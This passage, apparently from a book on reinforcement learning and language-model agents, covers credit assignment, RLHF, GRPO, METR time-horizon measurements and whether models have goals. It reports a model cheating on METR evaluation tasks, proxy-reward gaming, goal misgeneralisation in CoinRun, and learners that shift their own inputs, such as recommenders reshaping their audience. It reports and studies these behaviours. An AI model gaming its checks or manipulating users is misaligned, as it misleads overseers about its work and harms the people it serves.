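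The backgammon program TD-Gammon showed that the method could work on a much larger problem. Backgammon has about 10<sup>20</sup> positions, and Barto estimated that a conventional method would have needed over a thousand years to go through them once on the computers of the time. TD-Gammon instead learned only from positions that came up in its games. A version with no expert knowledge of the game tied with the best existing programs after 300,000 games. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 used features designed by experts. Version 1.0 lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games, and version 3.0, after 1.5 million training games, beat another top player by 6 points over 20 games. These are small samples for a game with dice, but later analysis of individual moves also favoured the program, and leading players adopted some of its openings.

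Version 1.0 chose its moves by looking only at the positions it could reach immediately. It could still play for the end of the game, because the value it gave each position was a prediction of how the game would end. Sutton and Barto point out that, in general, a system with perfectly accurate values can choose the best long-run action by looking one step ahead. The number of steps a system searches is therefore not a reliable measure of how far ahead it takes consequences into account.

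Something similar may happen in the brain. In experiments that Barto describes, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that neurons that release dopamine respond strongly to a reward only when the animal doesn't expect it. As the animal learns that a signal comes before the reward, the response moves from the reward to the signal. A temporal-difference error behaves the same way. In the Spanish example, once C's value is close to 1, the exam result is no longer a surprise, so the error is small.

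### Why long delays are hard to learn from

In the three-state example, A's value did not change until the third episode. With a separate state for each of the tutor's eighty-four lessons, the value at the start of the course would not change until the eighty-fourth learner took the exam. If the tutor taught one learner at a time, that would take more than nineteen years, and the change would be too small to notice. Methods between the two extremes pass each error back through several earlier states at once, so the early values change sooner.

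Delays also make learning noisy, because other things happen between the action and the result. Suppose one version of lesson 30 raises the exam mark by one point more than another version, and luck moves the mark up or down by one point on each of the eighty-four evenings, depending on how tired the learner is. By the exam, the luck adds up to a typical swing of about nine points. The tutor would have to try each version on 672 learners for the one-point difference to be twice its typical random error. If a quiz straight after the lesson showed the same one-point difference and depended only on that evening's luck, eight learners for each version would be enough.

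A learner may also fail to find any reward. If an AI tutor starts with random lessons and gets a reward only when a student passes a difficult exam, it may teach for years without one, and so have no credit to assign to its lessons.

Discounting can reduce the noise. If the tutor gets a quiz score every evening, each with one point of luck, then luck again typically shifts the undiscounted total by about nine points. With γ at 0.9, it shifts the discounted total by only about 2.3 points, because the later evenings hardly count. But the tutor also loses most of its information about lessons whose benefits appear late. Sutton and Barto report that the glider gained more height as γ rose, and the most at 0.99, so a designer who had chosen a much lower value to make learning easier would have got a glider that climbed less.

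Another remedy is to give rewards along the way. Reddy and colleagues first rewarded the glider at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This didn't work for flights of a realistic length. They then gave it a reward every second, based on how fast the air around it was rising and whether the rise was speeding up. The glider learned to spiral upward inside a column of rising air, and it almost stopped hitting the ground.

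This worked because rising air lifts a glider. Other intermediate rewards can lead a system away from its goal. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if it loses the game. A tutor rewarded for results on nightly vocabulary quizzes might teach words that are easy to remember for an hour. Sutton and Barto recommend leaving the reward alone and giving the system a first guess at the values instead. A chess program could start by valuing positions in which it has more pieces, then learn from its results when that guess is wrong. Trainers can also begin with an easy version of the task and gradually make it harder, as B. F. Skinner did with animals.

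Still, a reward that differs from the designer's goal is sometimes the better choice. Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which learners with limited time or information came closer to the designer's goal when they pursued a different one. They compare such rewards to taste. An animal can't measure the nutritional value of most foods, and finding a healthy diet by experiment would take too long and be too risky, so evolution made certain tastes rewarding. This worked well for our ancestors but works less well for people now that sugar is cheap and easy to get.

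A system can also shorten the chain of decisions by choosing whole courses of action, which researchers call options. An option consists of a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. Someone planning a trip to another continent chooses between flights, not individual muscle movements. If the tutor chose week-long units, such as one on past tenses, it would make twelve decisions instead of eighty-four, so credit for the exam result would be passed back through fewer steps.

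Options change how easily the tutor learns without necessarily changing what it prefers. In Sutton and Barto's version, γ still applies to every evening inside the unit, so the exam is as heavily discounted as before. However, the best plan made of whole units may be worse than the best plan made of single lessons. If a learner has mastered the past tenses by Wednesday but the unit's rule is to stop on Sunday, the tutor wastes four evenings.

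### Short-sighted training and far-sighted behaviour

A system's behaviour can show a different horizon from the one in its training objective. The glider's first reward measured height over a whole flight, but the glider never learned to act on it. Conversely, the coding model in *COBALT* works through many revisions, although its training scored one revision at a time.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, looked for a more troubling version of this reversal. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A program that predicts which news stories people will click on can become more accurate by predicting better, but also by recommending stories that make people more predictable or drive away those who are hard to predict. The designers presumably want only the better predictions.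 A myopic objective seems to guarantee this, because changing the audience improves accuracy only later.

The researchers tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |

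Defecting always brings ½ more now but lowers the next reward by 1, so cooperating yields more discounted reward if γ is above ½. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learners should have defected. Learners trained alone by a standard method almost always did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then slightly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. Each learner still had a γ of 0, and the method selected learners only by their reward on the last round of each interval. With large populations, the learners nevertheless often cooperated.

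Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do. They tested this by replacing the population method with an outer learner that maximised total reward over one or more rounds. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one round, as expected, since the outer learner then had a longer horizon.

The other explanation is that a learner's present choice usually resembles its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now probably gets 0 because it probably cooperated last time too, while one that is defecting probably gets −½ because it probably defected last time. A method that compares learners by their latest reward will therefore tend to favour the cooperator, even though that reward covers only one round. This could explain why population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected learners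 after every round.

The researchers found the same effect in a single learner without any selection. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with γ at 0. It chose the action with the higher estimate about 90% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, but the researchers had given it an unusual start, with a made-up record of defecting for −½ and a first round that followed a cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The runs show that a myopic learner can get stuck in far-sighted behaviour, but they are weak evidence that this happens often.

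Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The program learned to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among programs with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and they designed it so that recommendations would change the audience. The results are evidence that a training method can increase such changes, but not that real news services work this way.

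Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place, so it no longer benefits from its own sacrifice. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners trained alone, although cooperation remained as high as 20% in one setting with a small population. The method also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to how much the audience changed. They think the method doesn't suit that case because the audiences become different over time, and a learner adapted to one may do badly with another.

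People who choose between programs could have the same effect as population-based training, though the experiments did not test this. Suppose a company tries ten programs that choose advertisements, each trained only to get the next click, and at the end of each month copies the one with the most clicks. If one happens to show advertisements that bring visitors back more often, the company will tend to keep it. Over a few years, the company could end up with a program that is very good at bringing people back, even though nobody trained it for anything beyond the next click.

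## How language models became agents

A plain chatbot and a coding agent can contain the same language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers turned language models into agents through several changes, mostly between 2021 and 2026. Some changes let the model's outputs affect its later inputs, some let the results of its actions guide it during a task, and others used results to update its weights. Developers built the software that lets models act before they did most of the training that makes models good at it.

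### Predicting the next word

A language model first learns from text that people wrote. It predicts the next word in a passage, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more likely. (Models work with pieces of words, called tokens, but the difference rarely matters here.) The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of France is", the error is 1.39. At 0.5, the error falls to 0.69.

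This is imitation learning, because the text supplies the correct answer every time. The model's guesses don't affect what comes next in training, so even if it predicts "Lyon", the passage continues with "Paris". Once people use the model, however, each word it produces becomes part of its input. If it writes "Lyon", it has to continue a passage that contains its own mistake.

A model with only this training is also awkward to use. Given the question "How do I boil an egg?", it may produce five more questions about eggs, because some web pages continue that way.

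### Training on people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fixed much of this awkwardness, although researchers first used it on agents that acted over many steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, though nobody had written a formula defining one.

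Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, adapted the method to written answers:

- Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
- Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
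- The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of r<sub>A</sub> and answer B a score of r<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The training also penalises the language model if its outputs differ too much from those of the original model, since it might otherwise learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

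Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. The model was now learning from a score instead of a correct answer. But the score predicted what a person would think on reading the answer, so a recipe was scored without anyone baking the cake. Each episode also ended after one response, so the model got no practice in acting on what happened next.

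### A loop around the model

OpenAI's WebGPT, which Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues described in 2021, answered questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, the text of the current page and any quotations it had saved. It then issued a command, such as to search, follow a link or save a quotation, so its outputs determined what it read next. OpenAI trained it first on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser, then on comparisons of finished answers. People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, but that version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

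In *ReAct*, Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022) showed that a model could act in such a loop without further training. Their prompt contained a few worked examples that repeated a sequence of written thought, action and result. In *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that the combination helps because reasoning lets the model form and update a plan, while acting gathers the information the plan needs. In a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt with actions but no thoughts. A common failure with ReAct was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

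The program that runs such a loop is now usually called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds each prompt, runs the commands in the model's output, adds the results to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or a limit is reached. The results can therefore affect what the model does next, even if its weights never change.

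In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a harness that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a user's goal into subtasks and work through them. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but many users found that it got stuck in loops, ran up fees and rarely finished anything substantial. Several limitations probably contributed. The standard version of GPT-4 at the time could take in only about 6,000 words at once, so it lost access to early results. Auto-GPT also relied heavily on GPT-4 to judge whether a step had worked, whereas Shakey's monitor had checked a list of specific facts. And nobody had trained GPT-4 to finish long tasks. Cui and colleagues describe research which found that language models could perform the separate parts of planning, such as predicting the next state or detecting a conflict, but had trouble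 coordinating them toward a goal.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning but published few details of the method. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

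In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its report *DeepSeek-R1* how it trained a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. It rewarded the model only for correct results, which a simple program checked, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for this training because the language model might have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

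The learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Cui and colleagues give the formula for the score of each attempt:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solution scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every word of the right solution more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If all four solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

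During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. Using the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches without having been given examples of either. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added readable worked examples and further training, and R1 reached 79.8% on the same test.

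R1 learned from whether its answers were correct rather than whether people would like them. During this training, though, nothing outside the model responded until it had finished writing.

### One step or ten thousand?

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* formally contrasts training on single responses with training an agent over many steps.

| | Single response | Many steps |
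|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | One prompt | A partial view of the situation, updated after each action |
| What it can do | Write text | Write text or take an action, such as running a search |
| What happens next | The episode ends | The situation changes, perhaps partly by chance |
| Reward | One score for the response, r(a) | A reward at any step, R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) |
| What training maximises | E[r(a)] | E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)] |

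E is the average over the model's possible attempts, a is an action, s is the full situation and t counts the steps from 0. The right-hand objective is the discounted return. "Partial" matters because an agent repairing software, for example, sees only the files it has opened, and the fault may be in another.

The survey gives R1's checked answers a horizon of one step, but each token in a response can also be counted as a step. The GRPO formula that Cui and colleagues give adds up a term for every token, and all the tokens in a response share the same score. Counted this way, a 10,000-token solution is an episode of 10,000 steps with a reward at the end. A later method, group sequence policy optimization, treats the whole response as the unit. The horizon therefore depends on whether a step is a token or a whole response, even if the model, problem and reward are the same.

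Treating a whole solution as one step hides a credit assignment problem that becomes clear when each token is counted as a step. If the model goes wrong for two pages, notices its mistake and ends with the right answer, GRPO makes the two bad pages more likely along with the rest of the solution.

However we count, the columns differ in whether new information arrives between actions, which makes this a better dividing line than the number of steps. When a model adds a word to its own reasoning, the result is completely predictable because the text just becomes one word longer. When it runs a search, it may learn something that it could not have worked out. For example, a model can find a mistake in its algebra by reasoning alone, but it has to check the file system to discover that a file is missing.

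The contrast is inexact in other ways too. The survey treats text as leaving the outside situation unchanged, but a question to a customer will change what the customer types next. It also requires a discount factor below 1 for agents, whereas some multi-turn training uses no discounting.

### A multi-turn training study

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained language models in five environments by reinforcement learning, mainly with a method called GRPO. They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and gave them no examples of experts doing the tasks. Each model acted, read the result and acted again, up to a maximum number of turns. At the end, it got a single reward between 0 and 1 for how well it had completed the task.

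The environments were websites modeled on real ones, a search engine for questions that need several searches, a crafting game, a grid of rooms with objects to find, and a simulated science laboratory. Several turns matter in the crafting game, for example, because a player may have to make one item before using it to make another.

The maximum number of turns was difficult to choose. In the search environment, with a limit of ten turns, performance rose quickly and then collapsed. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy results, trouble with credit assignment and useless habits that happened to accompany success. With a limit of five turns, training was stable, but progress levelled off. Their method, ScalingInter-RL, therefore starts with a low limit and raises it in stages, so that the model learns simple tasks before it has room for long explorations.

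The table gives success rates, in percent, for the larger model. The last column gives the best result among the commercial models they tested.

| Environment | Before training | After ordinary multi-turn training | With a rising turn limit | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| Crafting game | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
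| Grid of rooms | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| Science laboratory | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

The gains over the untrained model are large and appear in every environment. The benefit of raising the turn limit is less certain, especially on websites, where the scores are consistent with a test of about fifty tasks, so a four-point gain would be two tasks. The comparison with commercial models also needs care because the small model was trained in these environments, while OpenAI's o3 and the others were only prompted. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do well on the kinds of tasks they trained on, but that adapting to new environments and tools remains a challenge.

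One example shows what the training changed. The task was to find a popular post in a forum called "pittsburgh" and subscribe to it. The untrained model reached the forum, then clicked twelve times on a piece of text that did nothing. The trained model ran into a "Page not found" error early on, went back, used the search box to find a suitable post, and subscribed. On some websites, though, the trained agents reached the right page and then clicked, hovered and scrolled without extracting the answer. In the laboratory, when an experiment failed, one agent answered from memory instead of finding out what had gone wrong. The larger model scored zero at mixing chemicals with either training method, while o3 scored 40%.

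The learning method also made a big difference. On the crafting game, the smaller model reached 75% with GRPO and 28% with REINFORCE++, which Xi and colleagues found more sensitive to lucky and unlucky runs. The 3-billion-weight model trained with GRPO beat the 7-billion-weight model trained with REINFORCE++ in all three environments they compared.

This kind of training brings the separate changes together. The model's actions affect what it sees, results steer it within a task, and the final result changes its weights, though usually only until training ends. (Whether the resulting model has goals is a further question.)

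### New abilities or better use of old ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) started a dispute about what outcome training does. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training by giving each many attempts at every problem and counting how many problems it solved at least once. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

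Suppose an untrained model solves a problem 1% of the time. With 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 92%. Training might raise its success rate to 90% per attempt, which is a large practical gain, but the untrained model could already solve the problem given enough attempts. The trained model may also have stopped trying unusual approaches that occasionally solved other problems.

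GRPO makes this outcome fairly likely, since the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with video games, where reinforcement learning can turn very poor players into superhuman ones. A language model starts out much more likely to produce some outputs than others, so ordinary sampling seldom produces anything new.

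Szot and colleagues at Apple tried to improve the exploration. Their agent writes a short strategy before each action, and they use a higher randomness setting for the strategy than for the action. Different strategies lead a phone-using agent to different screens, while adding randomness to its actions might only make it tap different points on the same button. During training, the agent also sometimes gets a strategy that failed earlier, along with any error messages, and has to criticise it and propose another.

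Given 2,048 attempts at each multi-turn coding problem, the untrained model solved 69% of the problems at least once. With one attempt, the best of the other training methods reached a success rate of 64%, and the new method reached 73%. This is good evidence that training can go beyond what a model finds by repeated sampling. It doesn't show that the model invented the new solutions without help, because criticism of earlier failures gave it information that independent attempts lack. The percentages also come from problems the model trained on, though Szot and colleagues report that it also improved on unseen tasks.

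Xi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. With 64 attempts, their trained model still beat the untrained one by 5.5% in the search environment and about 7% in the laboratory. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model often needed more than 64 attempts to catch up, so the two results don't contradict each other.

For agents, the distinction between adding abilities and bringing out existing ones may matter less than it seems. Suppose a task takes twenty consecutive steps, and a model can already do each one 80% of the time. It will finish the task in about 1% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will finish in about 82% of attempts. Training hasn't taught the model any new step, but the model can now usually complete the task.

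### How errors compound

The same calculation shows why long tasks are harder to complete. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any failure ruins the run, it completes n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

| Success per step | Step by which a fifth of runs have failed | Step by which half have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 99% | 23 | 69 |
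| 99.9% | 224 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,232 | 6,932 |

Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete ten times as many steps, on average, before making an error. This is one reason agents can seem to improve suddenly when the underlying model has improved steadily.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in 2023 to argue that models that produce one word after another are doomed, because long answers will almost certainly go wrong. R1's long chains of reasoning are a counterexample. The formula wrongly assumes that any failure ruins the run, but a model can make a mistake in the middle of a solution and still succeed if it finds the mistake later.

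Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and half of all runs reach about step 693 without any, compared with step 69 if the agent repairs nothing. Repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Repairs take extra steps, but for an agent that edits software these may add only a few minutes.

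An agent can't recover from a mistake that it can't detect or can't undo. It may write a program that passes all the tests but does the wrong thing, or send a confidential file to the wrong customer.

The simple formula is too optimistic when one mistake makes others more likely. The model that clicked on dead text twelve times had almost no chance of success after the first click, however reliable it had been before. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that imitation learning has this problem in general. A learner that copies an expert gets no practice in situations the expert never enters, so one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, and its total error can grow with the square of the episode's length. An agent trained on its own attempts does enter those situations, which may explain why the trained model handled a missing page correctly.

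### Measuring agents by task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. This length, called the "time horizon," is the time a skilled person would need to do the task, regardless of how long the AI takes.

A review on the blog emptysqua.re describes the method in METR's original paper. METR paid people to do software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded as the length of each task. It then gave the tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model, METR fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and found the length at which the chance is 50%, which is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon might complete 90% of fifteen-minute tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour ones.

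GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes, and o3 reached nearly two hours. Over this period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Using an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that growth had been faster since 2024, with the horizon doubling every 89 days.

Models then improved faster than forecast, and the test could no longer measure them precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and few long ones remained. According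 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An agent that learned from checks on its results may learn to pass them in ways its designer didn't want, and here the choice of how to count such runs changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

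In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour week, that task length is well beyond Cotra's forecast, although the tasks have changed since she made it.

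The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The trend could still be biased if more skilled people did the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

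Equal multiples of human time also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's small improvement in this 2-to-30-minute range could look like a large one.

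*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the measurements don't carry over to ordinary work. Naam takes the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from how the estimates were made, since they were converted from models' scores on a general capability index and not measured directly by METR. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace a week of somebody's work.

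The open-ended tasks in METR's update suggest one reason for the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer within seconds. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

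## Whether language models have goals

A coding agent may spend hours getting a program to pass its tests. Whether passing them is its goal depends partly on how the underlying model learned. Richard Sutton argues that a model trained only to predict text has no goal. A model trained on rewards is a harder case, because the same rewards could have produced any of several goals, or just a large collection of useful habits.

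### Sutton's argument

Sutton made his case in September 2025 in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and says that a system without one merely behaves. His argument about language models has four steps:

- A goal is about changing the world.
- Predicting text changes nothing, because the next word arrives whatever the model predicted.
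- A model that predicts text therefore has no goal.
- Without a goal, nothing makes one output better than another, so there is no right thing for the model to say.

Patel replied that the model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a "substantive goal", because the model has no influence on the tokens it predicts. That seems too strict as a general claim about goals, since an astronomer may want to predict an eclipse to the nearest second even though she can't move the moon. But she does things for the sake of the prediction, such as repeating a doubtful measurement. A language model in training does nothing comparable, because it outputs probabilities and a separate procedure adjusts its weights. One can therefore reject Sutton's definition of a goal and still doubt that the model is trying to be accurate.

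A language model's predictions don't affect the world during training, but once people use the model, they read its words, and in an agent, other programs carry out its words as commands. Sutton could reply that a falling rock also has effects without aiming at them. Training on recorded text gives a model no practice in choosing words for their effects. For example, writing a cliché might make the rest of a passage easier to predict, but the model can't learn to exploit this because the author has already written the rest.

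Patel also questioned whether these models lack any expectation of what will happen, since a model can give a sensible answer when asked how a user will probably respond. Sutton said that the model won't be surprised if the user responds differently, meaning that it won't change as a result. Patel then mentioned models that identify their approach as wrong halfway through a mathematics problem and start again. Sutton didn't accept this either. He seems to require a lasting change in what the system has learned, although his essay with Silver earlier that year also counted in-context adaptation.

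When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought mathematics was different because it is mostly computation, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. But developers now also reward agents for repairing software and using websites, where an agent often can't work out the result of an action in advance. If a reward for proofs can supply a goal, it is hard to see why a reward for working software couldn't. Sutton's argument therefore applies to one stage of training, and most of today's agents have been through later ones.

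### Characters with goals

Even if a text predictor has no goals, it can predict better by working out the goals of the people who wrote the text. For example, the next move in the record of a game between two strong chess players is usually a strong one, so a model will predict it better if it can work out what a player who wants to win would do. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas made the general point that a model can infer an author's beliefs and aims from the text so far and use them to predict what the author will write next.

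In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus distinguished the model from the characters in the text it produces, comparing the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a fox and the rabbit it is chasing without favouring either. A model can continue a swindler's letter with sentences designed to get the reader's money, then write a suspicious bank manager's reply designed to protect that money, without having either goal itself.

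These characters can seem to have something in mind when they don't. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had thought of a mouse would say "mouse" both times, so the chatbot probably never settled on an object.

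Sutton could accept all this and still say that a character's goal is no more real than Hamlet's wish for revenge. That comparison works less well for an agent than for a story. If a model plays a pushy salesman inside a program that can send emails, real customers get the emails. Anyone predicting what the agent will do in the next hour should consider what the salesman wants. That may be enough for the agent to have the salesman's goal by Dennett's standard, under which a system has whatever goals reliably predict its behaviour. The idea of characters is still useful because it suggests how easily the goal could change. A few new lines of instructions can replace the salesman with another character. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest, but doesn't necessarily remove the others.

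### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found that a model can aim further ahead than the next word. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word, and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The word it had selected therefore helped determine the words before it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among several studies that found such forward planning.

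A model trained to predict one word at a time can get better at it by preparing for later words. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so the words in the middle are easier to predict if the model can anticipate roughly how the line will end.

The result is evidence against the view that language models only ever consider one word at a time. It is weaker evidence against Sutton's view, because finishing a couplet changes nothing beyond the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after learning to predict text, so the experiment doesn't show what learning to predict text can produce on its own.

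### From reward to goal

Training on rewards addresses Sutton's complaint that there is no right thing to say, because some outputs now score better than others. One might then conclude that a model rewarded for X will pursue X. The argument is that training makes whatever earned reward more likely, so the model comes to bring about X reliably, even when something gets in the way. On this view, a system that does this has X as its goal and will therefore pursue X in new situations too.

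Rewarding a system for X doesn't show that it learned to pursue X if something else always accompanied X during training. In the best-known demonstration, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game called CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having learned to run rightward instead of collecting the coin.

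Alternatively, the system might pursue reward itself. Alexander Turner argued against assuming this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The training procedure uses reward to change the model's weights, but the model doesn't have to receive the reward as input. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the reward, and that computation may not represent reward at all. For example, an agent that has learned to run right can score perfectly without representing the score.

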